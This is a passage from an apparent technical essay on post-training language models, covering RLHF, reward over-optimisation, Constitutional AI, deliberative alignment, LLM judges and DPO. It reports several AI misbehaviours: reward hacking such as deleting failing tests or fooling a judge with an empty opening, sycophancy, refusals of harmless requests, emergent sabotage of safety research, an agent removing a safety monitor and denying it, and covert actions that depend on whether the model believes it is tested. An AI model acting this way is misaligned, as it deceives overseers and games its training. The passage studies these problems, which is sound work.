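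The effective number of environments is far below the count, because environments resemble each other and many tricks carry over. Deleting a failing test, for example, works in thousands of programming tasks. Applying this arithmetic to a million environments therefore overstates how many general strategies would overtake the local ones.

The calculation also applies to strategies that developers want, such as checking one's work and doing what the user asked. These strategies are useful in almost every environment too, and where the checks are sound, they get as much reward as reasoning about the grader. Reward-seeking has an advantage only in environments where the check doesn't match what the developers intended. Better checks would therefore reduce the pressure towards reward-seeking, but they would not remove an existing tendency, because a reward-seeking model passes a sound check as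 easily as any other model.

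## Rewards learned from human preferences

Even a reliable automatic check works only when a program can judge the answer, and for most requests it can't. Ouyang and colleagues report that about 57% of the prompts OpenAI's customers sent to its early models asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. Only about 18% asked for classification or question answering, which are easier to mark. When a program can't judge the answers, developers can show people several, ask which they prefer, and train a model to predict the choice. Using that model's predictions as the reward for RL is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

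### From comparisons to a score

The usual way to turn choices into a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score $r$ and assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,a) - r(x,b))}}.$$

Suppose a user wants a note declining a wedding invitation. A warm version scores 1.5 and a curt one scores 0.5. The gap is 1, so the formula predicts that 73% of people will prefer the warm note. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and no gap gives 50%.

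A reward model is typically a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of token probabilities. Its loss for each pair is $-\log P(\text{preferred} \succ \text{rejected})$. Suppose the model predicts a 73% chance that a rater will prefer a warm note to a curt one. If the rater picks the warm note, the loss is 0.31. If the rater picks the curt one, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap between the two notes' scores. Averaged over many raters, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the share of raters who prefer the warm note.

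This loss depends only on the difference between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to every score for one prompt doesn't change the loss, so scores for different prompts aren't comparable. This doesn't affect GRPO, which compares answers to the same prompt.

The reward model's score then takes the place of $r(x,y)$ in the RL objective. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the policy that does best on that objective is

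$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If the reference model writes the two notes equally often, the optimal policy with $\beta = 1$ writes the warm note 73% of the time, which is how often raters prefer it. With $\beta = 0.05$, the warm note becomes nearly 500 million times as likely as the curt one. Real runs usually stop before reaching this optimum, but they move towards it, turning a moderate preference into a near-certainty.

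### InstructGPT with and without the second stage

About 40 contractors ranked answers for InstructGPT, the model that made this recipe standard. They ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, because each answer appeared in several pairs. Processing all the pairs for a prompt at once prevented this overfitting. The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, because training a larger one could be unstable.

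The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of contractors in their training group 72.4% of the time, and those of contractors outside it 69.6% of the time. The models therefore predicted a new contractor's choices nearly as well as another contractor would have.

People preferred the RL model's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter supervised model 73.4% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1. The supervised model was a reasonably strong baseline, because the researchers had trained it for 16 passes over the demonstrations and chosen the version that the reward model scored highest. Its loss on held-out demonstrations started to rise after one pass, but human ratings kept improving, so even before RL, predicting demonstrations better did not always lead to better ratings.

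This comparison shows that the second stage as a whole helped, but it can't isolate the benefit of training on the model's own answers. RL also used information from the rankings, tens of thousands of extra prompts and about 12 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning. Any of these could account for part of the gain.

### What people can judge but not demonstrate

Lambert says preference training is largely about style and about subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. These include tone, how much detail is helpful, and when to refuse. A check can count a reply's words but can't detect whether the reply lectures the user.

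Comparisons also cover bad answers that nobody would write as a demonstration. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The model sometimes repeated itself until it ran out of tokens, and it often answered in English when users wrote in Hindi. Clean demonstrations never contain these failures, but a rater who sees one can mark it as worse than the alternative. The reward model also favoured English replies to Hindi prompts until the developers collected extra comparisons to correct it. The extra comparisons and new supervised examples together cut the rate of wrong-language replies on a hard test set from 75% to 1.5%.

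Refusals and tone improved too. Over the 15 versions, the share of harmless requests from users that the model refused fell from more than 20% to less than 5%, and the share of preachy replies fell from about 25% to under 18%. Each version combined supervised fine-tuning, preference training and RL, so these improvements can't be credited to RL alone. On the company's internal prompts, false refusals rose above 30% in the fifth and sixth versions before falling again.

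The sixth premise of the argument for the second stage is that the reward can distinguish good behaviour from bad in the states the model reaches. A person judging the model's current answers can often do this, so preference rewards seem well suited to the premise. During RL, however, the reward comes from a reward model trained on past judgements.

### The reward model has learner states too

A reward model learns from comparisons of answers that an earlier policy generated. For InstructGPT, most of these answers came from supervised models. RL then moves the policy towards answers that score well, which may be unlike any in the comparisons. The reward model then has to score unfamiliar answers, much as a model trained by imitation has to continue from unfamiliar prefixes.

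Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the consequences. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels and optimised policies against them. The smaller model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell, which is called over-optimisation. For RL, the gold score followed

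$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where KL measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The peak comes at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, and the score is back where it started at $d = e^{a/b}$. Whatever the constants, the whole gain is gone by the time the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. If the peak comes at a KL of 20, for instance, the gain has disappeared by 148.

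Gao and colleagues attribute this fall mainly to answers going beyond the range on which the reward model was trained, because random errors would not produce it. If the model's score were the true reward plus well-behaved independent noise, choosing higher-scoring answers would still raise the true reward, only more slowly than the score suggested. But if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after extra words have stopped helping.

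A KL penalty did not improve the trade-off in their experiments. The gold score at any given distance was the same with the penalty as without it, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

Direct alignment methods, which train the policy on the comparisons themselves without a reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula described how often GPT-4 preferred the trained policies' answers to reference answers. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

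More data helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model answers as draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that, with $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ answers, and the policy has no information about the rest. The best of many draws from a bell curve is only a little better than the best of a few, so the limit grows with the square root of a logarithm. Beyond a KL of roughly $\log(pM)$, further optimisation mostly exploits the reward model's errors.

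In the experiments, raising the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000 increased $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%, and the best achievable gain closely followed the predicted curve. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The tests selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model, so RL training might behave differently. The proof also assumes that developers choose the pairs without knowing which answers are good, so it doesn't cover comparisons aimed at an improved policy's answers.

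### Fresh comparisons

The standard remedy is for developers to gather new comparisons of the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model and run RL again. This resembles DAgger, the imitation-learning method that collects an expert's advice on the states the learner reaches. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) calls this remedy iterated online RLHF and reports that raters clearly preferred the resulting models to those trained on a fixed set of comparisons.

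Nie and colleagues measured how quickly a reward model goes out of date. Annotators compared replies in existing conversations and in live conversations they held with the language model. Guessing at random which of two replies an annotator preferred would be right 50% of the time.

| Reward model's data ends | Existing chats: its latest batch | Existing chats: the next batch | Live chats: its latest batch | Live chats: the next batch |
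|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 60.8% | 50.3% |
| 18 October 2024 | 72.1% | 55.7% | 64.4% | 51.0% |
| 18 November 2024 | 72.5% | 61.9% | 62.8% | 54.6% |

Within weeks, the accuracy of the September and October reward models on live chats fell close to chance. Adding the new batch restored accuracy to 72–74% on existing chats and 63–67% on live ones, with little or no loss on older batches. The users, characters and product features also changed between batches, so the drop wasn't due only to changes in the policy.

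RL over-optimised the twelfth version against a reward model. The reward model trained on user traffic scored the new version's replies above the old version's 70.7% of the time, but the one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. With real users, one measure of engagement was flat and the other fell by 2.9%. The share of replies containing emojis also jumped. The developers now treat a win rate above 65% as a sign of over-optimisation.

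They also ran RL twice from the same checkpoint, once on conversations from the latest model's traffic and once on conversations from earlier versions. The run on recent conversations produced 10.6% more engagement depth (how much active users engage) and 1.6% more engagement breadth (how many users engage) than the run on older ones. Since the model wrote the final reply in both runs, the difference came from the preceding conversation. This supports the claim that training should use states the current model reaches, although engagement is a questionable measure of reply quality.

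Gao and colleagues calculated that if $a$ and $b$ stayed constant, dividing a run into $k$ rounds of collection would add $b\,d\log k$ to the gold score. The peak would come $k$ times further from the starting policy and be $k$ times as high. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports less encouraging results from four rounds with small models and simulated raters. Over-optimisation shrank, but improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

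Their experiment also separates the effect of fresh data from the effect of more data. Training the reward model on every round's comparisons worked best, but training it on only the newest round's, with no more data than in the first round, still prevented the collapse that occurred in the first round at high KL. Restarting RL from the supervised model each round was the most reliable approach. Policies that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover, partly because their answers had become less varied, so RL had few distinct answers to compare.

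Updating the reward model during RL may not always require new human labels. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) proposes using the policy's own answers instead. Some rewards also stay reliable as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small model with a judge whose probabilities remained fairly accurate across 25,600 of the policy's answers per run. The average reward from the judge never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. But those tasks had an answer key, so the result may not carry over to judgements of tone or helpfulness.

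### Errors that raters reward

New comparisons can correct a reward model that misjudges what people prefer, but they don't help when people prefer the wrong answer. The best-known case is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with or flatters users when it should correct them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. They also found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

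Agreeing with a user is often right, though, so counting all agreement as sycophancy exaggerates the problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to judge whether users' claims were valid and how far each answer endorsed them. It then subtracted how often the preferred answer was the less agreeable one from how often it was the more agreeable one.

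| Comparison data | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public site) | +8.6 points | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | +1.5 points | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Raters prefer agreement only weakly overall, and much of that preference comes from cases where agreement is appropriate. This is evidence against the idea that raters generally like flattery. But Chatbot Arena's users did favour agreement with invalid moral claims, so the problem depends on who is judging and what developers ask them to judge.

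A weak preference among raters can have a strong effect on the model. Suppose people choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. If the reference model writes both equally often and $\beta$ is 0.05, the best policy under the RL objective gives the more flattering answer 98% of the time. Real answers are rarely equal in every other respect, and raters do notice some errors, so the reward for accuracy will often counteract this effect. It is less clear which part of training is responsible for flattery in practice. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that most earlier evidence is observational and doesn't separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the optimisation that follows.

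Developers can also cause such errors through their instructions to raters. InstructGPT was asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, and it answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using more representative groups of raters and checking before training whether the preference data favors agreeing with users who need correcting.

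### Situations that training leaves out

Human judgements, even good ones, directly correct a model's behaviour only in the situations where developers collect them. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that its training included too few prompts with false premises. But the model could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, although both were rare in its training data. Some of what a model learns carries over to new situations because it uses the same weights in all of them, but it is hard to predict what will carry over.

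Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025) gives a more serious example. The researchers gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then ran RL in some of the company's real training environments that they knew were open to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the reward had never encouraged, including trying to sabotage AI safety research. Because the researchers chose the environments and supplied the information, the study shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

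Preference training on chat prompts then improved the model's behaviour in chat, but the model continued to misbehave on agent tasks. This is expected if RL mainly changes behaviour in the states it samples, because a chat prompt never puts the model in the middle of a task with files to edit and programs to run. But the misbehaviour had spread well beyond the programming tasks. One possible reason the correction did not spread as far is that the model could earn the full preference reward by behaving well in chat, whatever it did elsewhere.

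The study found that three measures helped: preventing the cheating, broadening the safety training beyond ordinary chat, and telling the model during RL that cheating was acceptable in those tasks, which is called inoculation prompting. With inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

Inoculation prompting worked without correcting any of the cheating that the model sampled. Training still reinforces the cheating, but the instruction in the prompt makes the user's permission part of every state in which the model cheats. Without the instruction, training would reinforce the same actions in states where the user had not allowed them.

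## Rewards from written principles

Human comparisons take time to collect and go out of date as the model changes, and a developer who changes the aim of training needs a new set. The alternative is to write the aim as a list of principles, called a constitution, and have a language model apply it. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tried this for harmlessness. Their earlier assistant had learned to give stock replies such as "I can't answer that" to sensitive questions, because the raters who compared its answers had rewarded evasion. They wanted a model that declines harmful requests and explains why, and they wanted to train it without human labels for harm.

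### Critique and revision

The supervised stage starts from a model that RLHF has trained only to be helpful, so its first answers to harmful requests are usually harmful too. It works as follows:

1. Give the helpful model a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The model recommends an app for the job.
2. Ask the model to criticise its answer under a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. It writes that the answer would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
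3. Ask it to rewrite the answer. The new version advises against the idea.
4. Repeat the critique and revision with newly drawn principles, for four revisions in all.
5. Fine-tune a pretrained model on the original prompts paired with the revisions, mixed with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.

Bai and colleagues used 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful responses, about three-quarters of them written by a model. They read samples and judged that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm. A reward model trained on human labels scored each further revision higher for harmlessness and lower for helpfulness.

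The model's critiques of its own answers were often inaccurate or overstated, but its revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. For large models, asking for a revision directly worked almost as well as asking for a critique first. The model therefore didn't need to diagnose its mistake correctly to write a less harmful answer.

Crowdworkers then compared the resulting models in conversation. The supervised model was less harmful than the helpful model whose revisions it had learned from, but more harmful than a model trained by RL on human labels for both helpfulness and harm. It was less helpful than both of those models.

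### Own answers, other states

Most supervised fine-tuning starts from text that somebody else considers good. This version starts from a model's own bad answers, so the boundary between the two stages doesn't separate imitating others from correcting oneself. (Strictly, the answers come from a close relative. The helpful model and the model that learns from its revisions share their pretraining, but only the helpful one has been through RLHF.)

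Fine-tuning drops the faulty answer and the critique, and trains only on the prompt followed by the revision. The model learns to open with a refusal and a reason, but the data contains no examples of stopping after half a sentence that recommends the app. This stage therefore teaches the model to avoid the error but not to recover from it. The full transcripts contain both the error and its repair, so a developer who trained on them could teach some of both.

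Bai and colleagues give the supervised stage a more modest purpose, which is to shift the model's typical answers so that RL needs less exploration and training. The stage is therefore a warm start whose examples happen to target a similar model's errors.

### Feedback from a model

In the second stage, the supervised model generates two answers to each provoking prompt. A separate feedback model, usually a pretrained one, receives both as options A and B, along with a principle for choosing between them, such as which answer a wise and friendly person would be more likely to give. The probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B" become the label. The researchers trained a preference model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, then used the preference model's score as the reward for RL.

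During RL, the principles affect the policy only through a preference model. That model is trained on answers from the start of the run, so it can go out of date as the policy changes, just as a reward model trained on human choices can. The researchers used the same supervised model to generate the answer pairs and to start RL, expecting the match to help at least early in training.

Using the feedback model's probabilities as labels worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. When the model reasoned before choosing, however, it became almost certain of its choice, so the researchers limited those labels to between 40% and 60%. Under the usual preference formula, a label of 99% corresponds to a reward gap of 4.6 between two answers, and a label of 60% corresponds to a gap of 0.41. The limit keeps the feedback model's ranking of the answers but discards its high confidence. Without the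 limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

Crowdworkers found the RL models significantly less harmful than both the supervised model and the models trained on human labels for harm. The RL models were also almost never evasive. But with too much training, they became harsh towards users or added the same reassurance to most answers, telling people they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

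The comparison with human feedback overstates the new method's advantage. The human labels were collected when raters favored evasive answers, while crowdworkers in the final tests were told to prefer answers that engage, so part of the gap reflects the change in instructions. This change doesn't affect the gain over the supervised stage, but that gain can't be credited to on-policy sampling alone, because RL also added human helpfulness labels and nearly a million extra prompts.

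*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee et al., Google, 2023) compared AI and human feedback more cleanly. On summarisation, people preferred the policy trained on AI feedback to the supervised model 71% of the time, and preferred the policy trained on human feedback to the same model 73% of the time. When the AI judge was no larger than the policy, people still preferred the policy trained on its feedback 68% of the time.

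### Training on the text itself

A model trained with Constitutional AI never has to learn what its constitution contains. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) presents this as a weakness, since the model must work out the rules from labelled examples. OpenAI's method, which it used for its o-series reasoning models, puts the rules into the training text:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
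2. Place the relevant safety policy in the model's instructions and sample its reasoning and answer, which will tend to quote the policy.
3. Discard poor samples, using a judge model that can read the policy.
4. Delete the policy from the instructions and fine-tune the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall and apply the policy without being shown it.
5. Run RL with the same judge supplying a reward.

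The supervised data again comes from the developer's own model, this time generated with good advice already in its context. Fine-tuning then trains the model to behave the same way without that advice.

OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o both at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) and at answering harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. But o1 also reasons before answering and GPT-4o doesn't, so the comparison is weak evidence about either training stage. In the full paper, Guan and colleagues test the stages separately. Models that received safety data in only one stage scored between a model given none and the full method on disallowed content, response style and jailbreaks. Neither stage therefore fully replaces the other, although the experiment can't show whether RL's contribution comes from training on the model's own states or from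 the extra judgements.

Supervised training alone can make a model much safer. *STAR-1* (2025) matched 41,000 risky instructions with written policies for eight categories of harm, had DeepSeek-R1 reason about each instruction under its policy, and kept about 1,000 examples. Fine-tuning on these examples, without RL, improved safety by an average of 40% across four benchmarks and lowered reasoning scores by 1.1%. *Don’t Command, Cultivate* (2024) reports safety gains from prompting a model to think more carefully, which suggests that the model could already produce much of the desired behaviour before any safety training.

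*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) criticizes fine-tuning on quoted policies for giving the rule and the analysis of the case equal importance. If an example spends 120 tokens reciting a policy and 30 deciding whether it applies, four-fifths of the tokens in the loss train the model to recite. A reward on the answer avoids this bias because reciting the policy doesn't increase the reward unless the answer improves. However, the second stage does not erase what the model learned earlier. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces the unsafe answers that survive this kind of training back to the base model.

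### Scoring by rubric

General principles give a judge little to go on when a request is specific. A rubric is a list of criteria written for one prompt, each of which a judge model marks as met or not. Lambert classes it as prompt-specific AI feedback. With weights $w_k$ and marks $c_k$ of 0 or 1, a simple version of the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Suppose someone describes the symptoms of a heart attack and asks what to do:

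| Criterion | Weight | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to call an ambulance | 5 | No | Yes |
| Asks about current medication | 2 | Yes | No |
| Uses plain language | 2 | Yes | No |
| Stays under 150 words | 1 | Yes | No |

Both answers score 0.5, so GRPO treats them as equally good even though only the second gives the advice that matters. Developers can avoid this by giving no reward to answers that fail the first criterion. In other cases partial credit is useful because it lets the model learn from groups in which no answer is perfect.

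In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI trained models this way on medical and scientific questions. On the HealthBench medical test, their best version scored up to about 30% higher (relative) than models trained with a judge that gave each answer one overall grade. Rubrics helped small judges most. But HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, which gives models trained on rubrics some advantage. Its criteria were expensive to produce, since OpenAI had 262 physicians write more than 48,000 of them for 5,000 conversations. Language models usually write the rubrics used for training, and they may leave out the same considerations as the policy being graded.

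### What developers say about their 2026 documents

The texts have grown from 16 short principles into long statements of values. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) describes the constitution as a crucial part of training. Anthropic says Claude uses it to write several kinds of training data: material that teaches its content, conversations to which it applies, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers. The answers can be used for supervised fine-tuning and the rankings can train a reward model, so one text can supply both stages. According to a summary of Fast Company's *A Q&A with Amanda Askell, the lead author of Anthropic's new 'constitution'*, the model reasons about which responses fit the constitution, and RL then moves its behaviour towards them.

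The new version explains the reasons for its principles at length. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand why Anthropic wants certain behaviour to exercise judgement in new situations. Testing this claim about generalisation would require training otherwise identical models on the same rules, with and without the reasons.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives the reason for the change as models' need for good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The Spec is now based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company says it trains models to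 respect the boundaries the Spec sets.

Some of these rules concern learner states directly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes one requiring the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task shows signs of being a simulation, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. An agent typically meets those signs partway through a task, after many actions of its own. A developer can write a rule for such a state without having seen it, but RL can enforce the rule only if rollouts reach that state and the judge detects the violation.

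Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect its ideals. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI likewise admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. It adds that a week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

Existing measurements of adherence test finished models. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports that OpenAI tested adherence to an earlier Spec using model-generated prompts reviewed by experts, and that early results showed improvement. *Claude’s Constitution*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's document of the same name, records that Claude Mythos Preview scored lower on hard constraints than on other parts of the constitution, which is surprising if firm rules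 are the easiest kind to learn. Neither result shows how much of the behaviour came from training on the text, or from which stage.

### Judges that share the model's mistakes

All these methods need a judge that can tell good answers from bad. Bai and colleagues tested models as judges on 438 pairs of answers, each with a known better answer. Models got well over 90% of the first 221 pairs right, so the researchers wrote 217 harder ones. Large models chose considerably better when they reasoned first, and the trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would match preference models trained on human labels.

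In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of comparisons where neither declared a tie, slightly more than people agreed with each other. But when the two answers were closely matched, GPT-4 gave the same verdict after their order was swapped only 65% of the time. A developer can fix this by asking for a verdict in each order. GPT-4 also misjudged 14 of 20 comparisons of maths answers, including some on problems it could solve, because the answers it was judging misled it. The errors fell to three when it first solved each problem alone and then used its own solution as a reference.

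That remedy works only if the judge can solve the problem. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right, 20% contain an error that the judge catches nine times in ten, and 10% contain an error that the judge never catches because it makes the same one. The judge's verdict is correct on 88% of answers. If RL eliminates the first kind of error and the other answers keep their proportions, 87.5% of answers are right and the judge accepts all of them, including the wrong ones. Its accuracy has barely changed, but it no longer detects any errors, so further training with its verdicts can't correct those that remain.

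Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges favour models similar to themselves and that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as their abilities grow. One advantage of self-judgement is that the judge reads the answer as someone else's text. In Tsui's experiments, this made planted errors easier to correct, but it rarely helped with errors the models had actually made and missed. Lee and colleagues' result with a same-sized judge shows that self-judgement can still be useful for summaries, where bad ones are fairly easy to spot.

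RL also rewards the policy for exploiting the judge's errors. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run that collapsed when the policy learned to write only an opening such as "Thought process:", which often earned full marks without a solution. Other judges, including leading commercial models, made the same mistake. Training a judge on such empty answers, labelled as wrong, largely fixed the problem, but someone had to notice the trick first.

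### Vague and conflicting principles

The judge has to interpret a vague principle. Anthropic's *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) tested an extreme case, a constitution that amounted to doing what is best for humanity. Large models generalised surprisingly well from it, though longer lists of principles gave better control over particular harms. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* notes that the 2026 constitution relies mostly on broad standards instead of clear-cut rules. Standards cover cases that nobody foresaw, so they suit the states the learner itself reaches, but two judges can apply the same standard and disagree.

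Principles are harder to apply when they conflict. Mowshowitz accepts OpenAI's five values but points out that they often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs* (2025), Zhang and colleagues measured this problem for earlier documents, using more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two legitimate values. On the requests where OpenAI's models disagreed most with each other, they violated OpenAI's Spec 5 to 13 times as often as usual. The models that judged compliance agreed with each other only moderately.

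Random disagreement between judges mostly adds noise. Bai and colleagues sampled a new principle for each comparison and found that this made the preference model more robust than using one principle throughout. But if every judge settles a conflict the same wrong way, averaging their judgments won't remove the error, and RL will teach the policy to settle it that way too.

### Citing a principle without following it

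A model trained to reason about policies can quote the right one and still break it, for instance by deciding that someone who asks how to steal card details must be a security tester. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) describes a standard safety reward that depends only on whether the final answer violates the specification. This reward penalises a harmful answer however good the reasoning looks, but it doesn't penalise a safe answer that follows from a misreading of the policy. Guan and colleagues hid the reasoning from their judge during RL because rewarding reasoning that looks good could teach the model to write deceptive reasoning.

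In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI examined whether a model that cites written principles also follows them. They trained o3 on principles against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information or breaking a rule, and tested it on tasks unlike those in training. Its rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%. But its reasoning often mentioned that it might be facing an alignment test, and covert actions became more common when the researchers suppressed that awareness. Some of the improvement therefore depended on the model believing that someone was checking, as it would in a model that seeks reward.

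## Whether the model's own samples or the reward does the work

Whatever the source of the reward, replacing SFT with RL means that the model trains on its own text and learns from a score instead of target tokens. If the argument for the second stage is right, the benefit comes from the model training on its own text. Testing this requires methods that make one change without the other. Nie's distinction between where the states come from and where the signal comes from helps identify them.

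| | Learns from target tokens | Learns from a score or comparison |
|---|---|---|
| States from a dataset | Supervised fine-tuning | Offline preference training |
| States from the learner | On-policy distillation | On-policy RL |

Methods in the same column differ in their states, and methods in the same row differ in their signal. SFT and RL differ in both, so comparing them can't show which change mattered.

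SFT only raises the probability of the text it trains on, but training on a score or comparison can also lower the probability of a bad answer. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) calls this a negative gradient. It found that negative gradients and on-policy sampling each improved results and had complementary benefits. Both mattered most when the starting model rarely wrote the best answers. When it already wrote them often, offline supervised training could do well. Offline preference training has a negative gradient without any new sampling, so some of RL's advantage over SFT may not come from the model's own samples.

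### Direct preference optimization

The best-known offline preference method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It trains the policy on pairs of answers, with no separate reward model. The starting point is the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving it for the reward gives

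$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every policy therefore implies a reward function. $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt compete. Putting the difference in implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the DPO loss for a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$:

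$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose that $\beta = 1$ and that training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. The implied reward gap is $\log 4$, so the model predicts an 80% chance that a person would choose the preferred answer.

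The loss can also fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely. If both answers start at a probability of 0.2, and training cuts the preferred one to 0.1 and the rejected one to 0.01, the predicted chance that the preferred answer wins is 91%. The 29 percentage points that the two answers lost have gone to answers that nobody compared. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) saw preferred answers lose probability in all their runs, most clearly in the offline ones.

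DPO can also be run online. The model writes several answers, a reward model picks a better and a worse one, and training applies the same DPO loss to that pair. Online and offline DPO share a loss but differ in who wrote the answers, so comparing them is a good way to isolate the effect of the states the model is trained on.

### Why sampling should not help

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) begins with a reason to expect no benefit from online training. Labeling new answers with a reward model can't add information about preferences that was missing from the comparisons the model learned from. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can lose information about its source but can't create any. With enough computing power, someone could work out the best policy from the reward model without sampling from the current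 policy.

They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the two routes end at the same policy. The simplest version leaves out the reference model and has RL maximise the average reward plus the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are. Suppose that every reward function the reward model can represent has the form

$$r_\pi(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

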